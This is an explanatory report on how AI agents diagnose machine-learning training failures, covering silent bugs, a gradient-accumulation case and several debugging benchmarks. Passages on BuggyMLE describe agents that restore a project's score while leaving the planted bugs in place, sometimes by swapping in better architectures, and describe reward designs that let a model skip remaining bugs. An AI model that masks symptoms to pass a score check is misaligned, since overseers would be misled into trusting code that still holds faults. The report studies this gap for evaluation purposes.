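# AI agents and root-cause analysis of machine learning training failures

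## What it takes to find the cause of a training failure

Root-cause analysis of a training failure means finding out why a machine learning model trained badly. The training run may have crashed, stalled or wasted computing time. It may also have finished normally but produced a model that is worse than its developers intended or behaves differently. The fault can lie in the training code, the data, the hardware, or the program that scores the model's answers. Engineers do much of this work by hand, and it takes a long time. In *Plumbline*, a paper on Amazon's system for checking training runs, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a production platform where failures escalated to specialists took 34.7 hours on average to diagnose, and 41.9 per cent of them took more than a day.

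Some companies now use AI agents for part of the work of diagnosing training failures. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. To judge how well agents diagnose failures, you need some knowledge of how training works and what counts as a finished diagnosis.

### The training loop

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights in a loop. The program runs the model on a batch of examples from the training data. A loss function compares the model's predictions with the correct answers and returns a single number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The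 optimiser uses the gradient to move each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one optimiser step, and the loop repeats with the next batch.

For a language model, the examples are pieces of text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent, and a loss of 4.0 means about 2 per cent. Developers plot the loss at each training step to see whether it falls.

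Reinforcement learning works without a correct answer to copy. The model produces an output, a reward function (a piece of code or another model) scores it, and the optimiser makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the reward function has a mistake, the model learns the wrong behaviour, and the reward can still rise.

### Crashes and silent bugs

A crash is relatively easy to diagnose. The program stops, and an error message usually gives the line where it stopped. That line may be far from the fault, but the engineer knows that something is wrong and has a place to start. A silent bug gives the engineer no such warning or starting point. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines it as a wrong computation or behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message.

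Training code is prone to silent bugs for two reasons. First, nearly everything in it is an array of numbers, and an array with the right shape but the wrong numbers raises no error. Second, the optimiser will lower whatever loss the code computes, even if that loss is wrong, and the model often learns to compensate for the bug. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 guide, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, describes a developer who mirrors some training images to add variety but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can still work fairly well because it can learn to detect the mirrored images and flip its predictions for them. In another of the guide's examples, a developer means to cap the gradients but caps the loss instead, so training ignores the most unusual data. Neither bug causes a crash, but both make the model somewhat worse.

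Wen and colleagues encountered a more severe fault that also raised no error. When one framework loaded the released weights of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, it swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 of the model's expert sub-networks. The matrices are square, so checking their shape could not reveal the swap. Training began at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the weights are loaded correctly. The loss still fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training, which do not test the loss value itself.

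Wen and colleagues at Amazon found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 (52 per cent) were silent, and at least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed the checks on the whole run. They also cite an earlier study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3 per cent gave incorrect results without a crash. That figure probably understates how common silent bugs are, because developers can only fix bugs that somebody has noticed. Wen and colleagues could find unnoticed bugs because they compared each part of training with a trusted reference. But they tested newly released models, which are likely to have more faults than usual, so their 52 per cent is not an estimate for training in general.

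A person or a check has to notice that a run has gone wrong before the search for the cause can begin. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) states that no universal check is feasible for silent bugs because they appear in too many different ways.

### The steps of a diagnosis

Once there is something to explain, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the symptom, meaning what one observes when training fails. "The model is bad" is of little use. "The loss is 0.2 higher than in last week's run from step 500 on" can be checked.
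2. Reproduce it cheaply, with a smaller model, less data or one machine in place of many. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the shuffling and the starting weights, helps to keep chance out of the comparison.
3. Localise the fault, that is, narrow the search down to the file and lines, the data or the device where it lies.
4. Explain the mechanism by which this fault produces this symptom.
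5. Fix it.
6. Confirm the fix by running the failed job again with that one change.

In practice, engineers go back a step or two when a hypothesis fails. The time and compute each test takes matter a great deal, because a rerun of a large job can occupy many machines for hours. At each level of the search, the agent in the Amazon system picks the test that needs the fewest resources and could reject its current hypothesis. Karpathy's recipe includes many quick tests of this kind. A classifier that has learned nothing yet should start with a loss of −log(1/n) for n classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes, and any other starting value needs an explanation. A model that cannot memorise two or three examples perfectly has a bug somewhere, and checking this takes a minute.

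It is easy to stop too early, because four different results can each pass for finding the problem: removing the symptom, locating a fault, explaining the failure, and proving the explanation. Suppose the loss of a run shoots up at step 8,000. If an engineer lowers the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) and the spike goes away, she has removed the symptom without learning its cause. If she then finds that the batch at step 8,000 came from one damaged file, she has located a fault, or at least a suspected one. If she can add that the file repeats one character thousands of times, and that this produces an enormous gradient, she has an explanation, though it may still be false. To prove it, she has to remove the file, change nothing else, and see whether the spike disappears, ideally more than once, since the same code can give different results from one run to the next.

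Finding the root cause of a training failure means identifying the specific fault whose removal, with all else unchanged, removes the symptom, and explaining how that fault produces the symptom. This matters for judging agents, because a test that only measures whether the repaired program scores well again will give full marks to an agent that restores the score by lowering the learning rate, even if it never finds the fault.

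### A worked case: gradient accumulation

In October 2024 developers of several widely used training libraries learned that their software had been computing the loss wrongly. The error occurred during gradient accumulation, a technique for training with batches too large to fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). The program splits the batch into micro-batches, computes the gradient for each, and adds the gradients up before taking an optimiser step. In the example on Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation*, micro-batches of 8 examples and 4 accumulation steps give an effective batch size of 32. The result should be the same as processing all 32 examples at once.

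Training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch. Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, a post on the site of their fine-tuning library Unsloth, credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with discovering this in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with finding it again the week before they wrote. The problem is visible only when the two loss curves are compared, because each looks normal on its own. The gap can also be so small that most people would take it for rounding. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user training an image captioner reports a first loss of 4.0953 with one split of a 64-example batch and 4.0978 with another.

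Daniel and Michael first reproduced the failure. They kept the effective batch size at 16 and trained with micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. The loss was higher when they used more accumulation steps.

The popular explanation for the gap was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding up many small gradients loses a little each time. But others had already tried accumulating at higher precision, and the gap stayed. The rival explanation was a bug in the loss calculation. To test it, Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, so that the program only summed the losses, and all the curves coincided. A sum is the same however its terms are grouped, so the fault was in the division.

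The explanation takes only a little arithmetic. The program computed the mean loss per token within each micro-batch and then averaged those means. That is correct if all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, and texts rarely have the same length. Take two micro-batches:

| Micro-batch | Tokens | Mean loss per token | Summed loss | Correct weight of one token | Faulty weight of one token |
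| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 1/100 | 1/20 |
| Long | 90 | 4.0 | 360 | 1/100 | 1/180 |

The correct mean is (20 + 360) / 100 = 3.8. The faulty program computes (2.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.0, which counts a token in the short micro-batch nine times as much as a token in the long one. The gradient has the same weighting, so besides reporting the wrong mean, the program moves the model more towards the short texts than it should.

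The faulty loss can be too low, as in this example, or too high, as in the reports. If the micro-batches have m₁ and m₂ tokens and mean losses a₁ and a₂, the faulty loss minus the correct one is (m₂ − m₁)(a₁ − a₂) / 2(m₁ + m₂), here 80 × (−2) / 200 = −0.8. The error is positive when the shorter micro-batch has the higher loss per token. Daniel and Michael offer a proof that the faulty loss is always higher for two micro-batches of two texts, but they assume that every text has the same summed loss, which automatically gives short texts more loss per token. Short texts probably do tend to have more loss per token in practice, because a model has little context at the start of a passage. The formula also shows that there is no error when the lengths or the mean losses are equal, which no one would learn just from knowing which line is faulty.

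The fix is to sum the losses over all micro-batches and divide once by the total number of tokens, excluding padding (the filler that brings texts to equal length). Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published a day after the Unsloth post, describes this change in Transformers, the company's open-source model library, and explains another reason for the bug. The default loss function was inside each model's code and received one micro-batch at a time, so it had no access to the total. The general training program used it anyway for convenience. One can fairly call this design choice the cause too, at a higher level, and knowing about it is more useful for preventing similar bugs.

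A member of the Transformers team then published a small confirmation, *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024). He trained a model of 135 million parameters on a few hundred pieces of Wikipedia text, once with batches of 8 and once with two micro-batches of 4. The two runs' curves were close but different before the fix, and agreed to about five decimal places after it. It is less clear how much the bug harmed anyone's finished model. Daniel and Michael found that the trained weights drifted further from those of a full-batch run as the number of accumulation steps grew, but they did not compare the resulting models on any task.

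According to the same walk-through, training on several GPUs has the same fault, again because each GPU has only its own token count. An exact result requires the GPUs to exchange their counts, which takes time. In 2026 the library needed another correction, transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, because the new token count was too high for models that predict the next token. The change lists Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, as a co-author.

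The hard part of this case was arguably expecting the two curves to agree and refusing to attribute the gap to rounding. The rest was short training runs, reading code and some algebra, all of which an agent can do in principle. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on nearly the same task. It gives an agent a faulty project and free use of the command line, but no description of what is wrong. At Amazon, agents already trace real failures, while a human reviewer approves their plans and confirms each problem, though Wen and colleagues write that they are moving towards full automation. Two questions follow. The first is whether agents can find the true causes of training failures and not merely remove the symptoms. The second is whether people will still need to diagnose failures themselves, as a check on what agents report, if AI systems come to run the development of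 other AI systems.

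## Finding bugs planted in training code

The easiest way to get a training failure with a known cause is to create one. A tester takes a project that trains well, changes some lines so that it trains badly, and gives the result to an agent. These deliberate faults are called injected bugs. The tester can compare the agent's repair with the original lines, which serve as a right answer. With a real-life bug, people may disagree about the cause or may never have found it.

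Collections of bugs in machine learning code existed before the agents. Denchmark (2021) and Defect4ML (2023) both contain real bugs that developers reported.

In 2025 two groups published debugging tests for language models. MLDebugging, by Huang, Feng and colleagues, covers code that combines several libraries. DSDBench, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, covers data-science programs with more than one error, or with an error some steps before the program fails. People wrote or checked the tasks in both tests by hand. Wu and colleagues object that this makes such tests slow to extend, and that it is hard to vary their difficulty in a controlled way. For BuggyMLE, they had an agent plant the bugs.

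### How the bugs get in

Wu and colleagues, who work at Google and two American universities, started from 22 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given data set. One competition has photographs of dogs to sort by breed, another has recordings of whale calls, and another has online comments that may be insults. The competitions came with only the data and a scoring script, so the team first built a working project of several files for each. On average, these clean projects would rank in about the middle of the human entrants.

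An injector agent then reads a project and adds faults wherever they seem to fit, whether in loading the data, preparing it, building the model, training it, or writing out its predictions. It devises the faults itself, but must meet a quota of files, places and lines to change. A script runs the altered project and accepts the changes only if the project crashes or its score worsens by more than three standard deviations of the run-to-run variance, which is how much the score moves when the same code trains again with a different random seed. Where nobody had measured that variance, the threshold is a 10 per cent fall in the score. If the changes fail the check, the injector gets the reason and tries again.

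A drop in the overall score does not prove that each change did harm, so a second procedure undoes the changes, starting with the most suspicious, until the score returns to its clean level. It then adds each change alone to the clean project and measures its effect. In the first pool of 364 changes, 97 made no material difference to the final score, and the team removed nearly all of these from the tests with ten bugs or fewer.

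The procedure proves that a bug does damage on its own, but not that fixing only that bug in a project with ten would raise the score, because another bug may hide the gain. An agent that tries one fix at a time can therefore make a correct repair, see no improvement, and undo it.

Each project comes in four versions, with 1, 5, 10 or about 50 bugs. Wu and colleagues made the three easier versions by taking a project with many bugs and reversing them one by one, so the single bug in the easiest version is also in the versions with 5 and 10. For the hardest version, they first expanded the clean project to about twice its size and then had the injector add between 23 and 60 bugs. Only this version contains bugs that crash the program. The other three versions run to the end but perform worse than they should.

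The agent under test gets the faulty project, the competition description, and the clean project's score, which is a large hint. It does not get the clean code or the number of bugs, and it has to run the program itself to see how it behaves.

### What counts as a repair

Wu and colleagues use two formulas to compare scores before and after the agent's work:

- recovery = repaired score / clean score
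- progress = (repaired score − faulty score) / (clean score − faulty score), limited to the range from 0 to 1

They invert the first fraction when a lower score is better. Suppose a clean project classifies 90 per cent of images correctly, the bugs reduce this to 60 per cent, and the agent raises it to 87 per cent. Recovery is 0.87 / 0.90 = 0.97, and progress is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90.

Progress and recovery can differ a lot. In this example, an agent that changed nothing would have a progress of 0 but a recovery of 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, so a recovery of 67 per cent doesn't show that the agent undid any of the damage. In one project with ten bugs, a small untrained model fixed nothing and still finished with a recovery of 0.60.

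Full repair is much stricter and has three conditions. Recovery must be at least 0.99. The program must still run through the files that contained the bugs, so that an agent cannot bypass them with a new script. Finally, another language model (Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic) compares the site of each bug with the original lines and judges whether the agent fixed the fault or only covered it up. Every verified bug has to pass. The agent in the example above would fail the first condition.

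### The score comes back and the bugs stay

Wu and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, besides four versions of a small model that they trained themselves. The two strongest and one cheaper model did as follows:

| Model | Bugs per project | Projects fully repaired | Mean recovery | Individual bugs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
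| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 50 | 9.1% | 77.8% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 90.9% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 27.3% | 85.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 31.8% | 86.4% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | about 50 | 0.0% | 64.3% | 86.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 77.3% | 89.5% | 77.3% |
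| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5 | 18.2% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 0.0% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 50 | 0.0% | 41.3% | 54.6% |

With 22 projects per version and one attempt at each, a single project accounts for 4.5 percentage points. Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21, 7, 3 and 2 projects in the four versions. Sonnet 5.5 repaired one more project with ten bugs than with five, a difference that may be chance. The difference between generations of models is too large to explain that way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, seven months before Sonnet 5.5, fully repaired 27.3 per cent of the projects with one bug and none of the others.

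With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 has a mean recovery of 92.2 per cent, higher than with five, but it fully repaired only 13.6 per cent of the projects. Because mean recovery can overstate an agent's success, it is better to count the projects where the score returned to within 1 per cent of the clean one. Of the 14 that did, 11 still had at least one bug in the code.

The same gap appeared in a larger trial with an older model, Claude Opus 5, on 190 other projects that each had about ten altered places. The model restored the score in 69 per cent of the projects and fixed the verified bugs in 53 per cent.

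A score can recover while bugs remain, which Wu and colleagues attribute to improvements that strong models make elsewhere in the project. An agent might choose a better architecture or better settings that raise the score more than the remaining bugs lower it. Consistent with this, in 10 of the 22 projects with ten bugs, the version that Opus 5.5 submitted ranked above the clean original on the leaderboard.

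Agents know the target score and may well stop looking for bugs once they reach it, but nobody has measured this. One recorded run shows how much an agent can depend on the gap between its score and the target. The task was to identify which of three authors had written a sentence. Lower scores were better, and the clean value was 0.4156. After fixing seven bugs in a first round, the agent scored 0.4289, concluded that there were "still likely bugs", and found the other three. If it had instead switched to a better classifier and reached 0.41, it would have lost its best reason to keep looking.

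These results measure the difference between removing a symptom and finding a root cause. The difference matters outside the benchmark because the score covers only one data set. Even if a better architecture outweighs a bug's effect on that score, the bug is still in the code when someone trains on other data or reuses the file in another project.

Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained their own model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, to do these repairs by reinforcement learning. For projects with few bugs they could base the reward on the score together with some credit for editing the right places. With ten or more, fixing the worst bugs already brought nearly all of the score back, so the reward gave the model little reason to fix the rest. They changed the reward to

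reward = 0.5 × progress + 0.5 × share of bugs that a judge considers fixed.

In the projects with ten bugs each, the model fixed 15 per cent of the bugs before training and 80.9 per cent afterwards, the same share as Opus 5.5. The trained model fully repaired four of these projects, one more than Opus, but that lead is too small to mean much. The rise from 15 per cent is large enough to indicate that a fairly small model can learn to find remaining bugs when its reward depends on them.

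### Why ten bugs are so much harder than one

Opus 5.5 fixed 95.5 per cent of bugs when a project contained only one, but it fully repaired only 32 per cent of projects with five bugs and 14 per cent of those with ten. If it had fixed each bug independently with a probability of 0.955, it would have fully repaired 79 per cent of the five-bug projects (0.955⁵) and 63 per cent of the ten-bug projects (0.955¹⁰).

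Most of the collapse comes from multiplying the chances of fixing each bug, so it isn't evidence that bugs interfere with each other. If fixes are independent, the chance of fixing every bug in a project is the per-bug rate in the table's last column, raised to the power of the number of bugs. Opus 5.5 fixed 82.7 per cent of individual bugs in projects with five and 80.9 per cent in projects with ten. This gives 0.827⁵ = 0.39 and 0.809¹⁰ = 0.12, both close to the actual results. For Sonnet 5.5 the same calculation gives 0.28 with five bugs, where the actual figure is 0.27, and 0.18 with ten, where it is 0.32. Multiplication does not explain the smaller fall in the per-bug rate, from about 95 to about 82 per cent.

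The bugs may interfere with one another, for example when one hides the effect of another. The score may also be less helpful when there are several bugs, because with a single bug an agent can hardly restore the score without fixing it. Or the 22 bugs in the easiest version, which are the ones the team happened to leave until last, may just be easier than the other 198 or so. The 95.5 per cent rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 21 successes out of 22. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval goes down to about 78 per cent, and 0.78⁵ is 0.29, slightly less than Opus achieved. To settle the question, someone would have to give an agent each of the ten bugs alone and then all ten together. Wu and colleagues measured how much damage each bug does alone, but not how well agents fix each bug when it is the only one.

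Opus 5.5 left 19 bugs unfixed across the 15 five-bug projects it failed to repair fully. It typically missed just one of the five, though how much that matters depends on which bug it missed.

With about 50 bugs in a project, full repair is hardly a useful measure any more, because an agent would have to fix more than 98 per cent of individual bugs to have an even chance of fully repairing a project. Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86.3 per cent of the bugs but did not fully repair any project. Opus 5.5 fixed only 54.9 per cent but recovered more of the score. Judged by score alone, Opus did better, even though Sonnet did a better job of addressing the causes.

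### Bugs that leave the validation score alone

While it works, an agent can see the validation score, which the project computes on labelled examples kept out of training. The benchmark grades the final project on a separate test set with hidden labels. Wu and colleagues call a bug visible if it lowers the validation score, and silent if it only makes the predictions on the test set worse.

In the most striking example, an off-by-one error in the label numbering left the validation score at 0.953, but the test score was 0.017. This can happen when the program numbers the classes from 0 in one place and from 1 in another. If the validation code uses a single numbering throughout, validation doesn't reveal the error, even though almost every answer in the final file gives the neighbouring class.

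Wu and colleagues checked which bugs each of ten models fixed, and all ten fixed silent bugs less often than visible ones. Most of the models had the most trouble with faults in the code that formats and writes the predictions. Claude Sonnet 5 fixed 19 per cent of these faults, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 69 per cent and Opus 5.5 fixed 76 per cent.

A project for detecting insults shows how the search goes wrong. Its only bug, in a file called submit.py, added random noise to the final predictions. Before training, the small Qwen model ran the project and got a validation score of 0.804, against a target of 0.809. It treated this trivial difference as the symptom, spent 43 turns on it, adjusted how the program counts words, and finished without opening submit.py. The trained version had no score pointing to the bug either, but it read the code that writes the predictions, found the noise by its sixth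 turn, and removed it.

### How realistic the bugs are

Planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes people make, so Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate each bug from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (an honest oversight). Nearly half received a 4 or 5. One machine learning practitioner rated 30 randomly chosen bugs without seeing the model's ratings, and judged 27 of them plausible in a real project. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the bugs are realistic.

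A bug with the top rating involves a network's training mode. The program should turn this mode on at the start of every pass through the data, because the validation step after each pass turns it off. In the dog-breed project, the line that turns it on was correct but in the wrong place, so it ran only once, before the first pass. The program didn't crash, but some of the network's internal statistics stayed frozen for 44 of the 45 passes.

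All ten models fixed bugs rated 4 or 5 for realism least often. In a separate count of the lines left in the code, Sonnet 5 completely removed 16 per cent of these bugs and 27 to 28 per cent of the less realistic ones. If real mistakes resemble the bugs rated 4 or 5, the overall results somewhat overstate agents' ability.

However, requiring an agent to fix every bug is arguably too strict when the bugs are poor choices that no reader of the code could call errors with certainty. Many of the realistic bugs are of this kind, such as throwing away too many negative examples. In the project about the three authors, one "bug" limited the vocabulary to the 3,000 most frequent words, which an engineer without the clean version might reasonably leave alone. The injector also tended to add comments that justified its changes, which would mislead a human reviewer too.

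The test conditions probably hurt some models' performance. Wu and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering) and allowed the two strongest at most 4,096 tokens per reply. They also limited runs to 80 turns or fewer, but this does not explain the failures of Opus 5.5, which never reached the limit. Wu and colleagues tested no OpenAI models, although OpenAI has its own test based on real bugs from its experiments. Outside a benchmark, engineers seldom know what score a project would reach without its bugs.

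### Finding one wrong line

Agents now make almost no mistakes when locating faults in short programs. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 faults in 144 solutions to LeetCode programming puzzles. Each fault changed one expression on one line, for example a plus into a minus. The programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long. The researchers gave the agent the puzzle text and the faulty program, told it that there was exactly one bug, and asked it to name the line.

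OpenAI's Luna 6 and Sol 6.1 found 98.2 and 99.9 per cent of the faults without running any code, and Qwen 3.8 found 98.8 per cent. The models may have seen these puzzles during training, so Daxerer and colleagues also rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour. New variable names and useless extra code barely changed the results. Restructured loops and double negations lowered Luna 6's score by up to 3.8 percentage points, and in most of its new errors it identified a harmless double negation as the fault. Sol 6.1 stayed at 99.9 per cent.

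They then offered the agents a debugger, which stops a program at a chosen line and shows its variables, and a way to run the program. When instructed to gather evidence with these tools, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 eliminated more than 60 per cent of their remaining errors on the rewritten programs, but every model used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When using the tools was optional, all three models almost never opened the debugger, but Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 still achieved most of the reduction in errors. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually ran the program and looked at the output, while Luna 6 mostly just read the code.

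The length of the code is only part of the reason Opus 5.5 leaves a fifth of the bugs in a training project with ten. The strongest agents in BuggyMLE edited the code at nearly every bug site, so they did reach the right places. But training code has no equivalent of a LeetCode puzzle's exact statement of what the program must return, which makes any line that prevents that result wrong. Nothing in a project specifies how many words the vocabulary should have, for example, and the only evidence against a bad value is a score that many other things affect. An agent in BuggyMLE also has to fix the bugs it finds and does not know when it is finished.

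Wu and colleagues found some evidence that scattered repairs matter. Across eight public coding benchmarks, the size and spread of the required changes accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in average success, while the size of the project accounted for less than 5 per cent. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the fall in success from one bug to ten.

### When the requirement is known

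Machine learning code can be incomplete even when the requirement is clear. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to make a stated change to a real open-source project, such as rejecting malformed records or computing a feature the same way in training and in the finished product. Each task comes with a correct solution, a plausible but incomplete one, and tests that the incomplete one fails. The benchmark has 212 tasks from 31 projects, and the evaluation used 187 of the tasks.

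The best of six agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 31.2 per cent of the tasks and passed 68.7 per cent of the individual tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 19.4 per cent and passed 52.9 per cent. These models are older than the best ones in BuggyMLE, so current agents would probably do better.

These results are only indirect evidence about diagnosis, because the agents did not have to find an existing bug. They show how agents fail once they know what to do. In 57 per cent of Codex's failed tasks the code did the wrong thing, and in another 21 per cent an import was missing or broken. Test failures also cluster within tasks. If each of the roughly seven tests per task had an independent 68.7 per cent chance of passing, only about 7 per cent of tasks would be complete. One broken import can make every test in a task fail, but that kind of failure is at least easy to notice.

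### Whether diagnostic tools help

An engineer who suspects the data will check for missing values, compare class sizes or plot the loss before changing any code. Agents often skip these checks. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that replaces the model with a different type before checking whether the inputs were on a common scale.

They built 67 tools for such checks. To make each one, they looked at a failed run, asked what information the agent had lacked, wrote a tool to supply it, and kept the tool if a new run did not fail the same way. Then they tested several models on 25 tasks, ten times each, with and without the tools.

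Access to the tools alone did not improve results. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 65.2 per cent of runs without the tools and 61.2 per cent with them, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 64.8 to 62.4 per cent. Gemini's drop amounts to ten fewer successes in 250 runs, which could be chance. When Yu and colleagues also advised Gemini on which checks to run and how to react to the results, it succeeded in 74.4 per cent of runs. That advice drew on the known solution, so this is not a fair score for Gemini, but it suggests that the tools supply useful information to an agent that knows how to use it.

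Training had a larger effect. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, first on recorded runs of the advised Gemini and then by reinforcement learning. Its success rate with the tools rose from 35.6 to 69.2 per cent. On ten further tasks with new data sources or new quantities to predict, the rate rose from 31 to 48 per cent.

When the tools' reports were hidden from the trained model but it could still call the tools, its success rate fell by 14.8 percentage points. When the reports were only reworded, it fell by 0.8 points. So the model was acting at least partly on the content of the reports.

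An agent passes this test if it improves a starter project's score by more than 10 per cent (and by at least 0.01). It can do that by finding and fixing the fault in the project, or by replacing the model with a better one and leaving the fault in place.

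## Finding real bugs from a laboratory's own experiments

OpenAI has built two tests from problems that occurred in its own research, rather than from planted bugs, which are someone's guess at what goes wrong in practice. It publishes the scores in its system cards, the documents released with new models to describe their abilities, risks and safeguards. Both tests appear in the section on self-improvement, where OpenAI judges how much the model could speed up the development of other AI models.

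OpenAI tests this skill because bugs waste compute and can make research ideas take much longer to test, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also expects debugging to be one of the first research skills to improve, because many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but don't require new infrastructure.

### Problems that delayed a project

The older test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), has 20 problems that each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, hence the name. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs and product launches. The model gets the code and the files that the run left behind, and has one attempt to explain the problem, which might be an unexpected drop in performance, strange training metrics or a subtle mistake in the code.

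OPQA comes close to root-cause analysis as the first section defined it, because the model has to explain the failure and cannot pass by raising a score. OpenAI was already using the test for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model. Models did very badly. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models compared, at 5.8 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz gives GPT-5.5's score as 1.7 per cent in *GPT 5.5* (2026), his review of the card.

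The newer model's lower score is almost no evidence that it is worse at diagnosis, because the two scores differ by less than one problem. With 20 problems, 5.8 per cent is about 1.2 problems and 1.7 per cent is about 0.3. Neither is a whole number, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.

OpenAI dropped OPQA in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a review found that some of the problems were unsolvable under test conditions, which made the results harder to interpret. OpenAI does not say how many or why. A problem can be unsolvable if the files lack the decisive evidence. For example, an engineer who suspects a faulty machine can move the job to another machine and see whether the problem goes away, but a model that has only the old logs may be unable to tell a faulty machine from a bug in the code.

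Unsolvable problems probably don't explain the whole result, though. If half of the 20 problems were unsolvable, GPT-5.3-Codex would still have solved only 12 per cent of the rest. It would have solved half of the solvable problems only if 17 or 18 of the 20 were unsolvable, and OpenAI's statement that "some" were unsolvable suggests a smaller number. The solvable problems were probably hard for the models, or the grading was strict.

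### The debugging evaluation

The second test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, is still in use. It has 41 real bugs from research experiments at OpenAI, which experienced researchers took hours to days to solve. The scores have risen quickly:

| Model | Date | Score | Equivalent out of 41 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 50.5% | 20.7 | 36–65% |
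| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 50.8% | 20.8 | 36–65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 67.8% | 27.8 | 53–80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 68.3% | 28.0 | 53–80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 78.05% | 32.0 | 63–88% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from its system card, where OpenAI says it is not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking's. The three GPT-5.6 scores are from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which lists GPT-5.5 at 50 per cent. The newest score is from the GPT-6 Astra system card. The last two columns are calculated from the scores. There is no score for the August versions of Sol and Luna because OpenAI judged them similar to the July versions and did not rerun its self-improvement tests (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 – August Updates*, 2026).

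The intervals are wide because there are only 41 bugs. If the bugs were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, Astra's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 88 per cent.

Astra solved four more bugs than Sol. Both models worked on the same set, so the comparison depends on the bugs that only one of them solved. The strongest case for Astra is that it solved every bug Sol solved and four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, Astra would be the one to solve all four by chance one time in 16. OpenAI calls the improvement meaningful, and it may well be, but this test alone is weak evidence for it. The rise of about 11 bugs since GPT-5.5 is too large to attribute to chance.

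The cost of a given score has also fallen. Luna matched GPT-5.5's score less than three months later at a fifth of the price per token.

OpenAI's guess that debugging ability would come early seems right so far. In another of its self-improvement tests, the agent has to make a small language model train faster on a single GPU. Sol cut the training time by 9.69 per cent, while the best human solution cuts it by 72.38 per cent. The two tests have different scales, but Sol dealt with two thirds of the bugs and was far behind people at improving a program that already worked.

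### What counts as solving a bug

Astra's score of 78.05 per cent equals 32 out of 41, but it may not have fully diagnosed 32 bugs. Terra's score corresponds to 27.8 bugs, so OpenAI must average several attempts or give partial credit. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.5 figure a median, which suggests several attempts. If it also gives partial credit, the intervals in the table are, if anything, too wide.

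OpenAI does not give the grading rule for the main score. The GPT-5.5 card does give one for a side analysis of whether success depends on how long a bug would take a person. In that analysis, an answer passed if it gave any help that would unblock the researcher, even a partial explanation of the cause or a partial fix. This is a sensible measure of usefulness, since knowing that the fault is somewhere in the data loader can save a researcher an afternoon. But she still has to find the fault and show that it produces the symptom, so a pass under this rule does not require a complete diagnosis.

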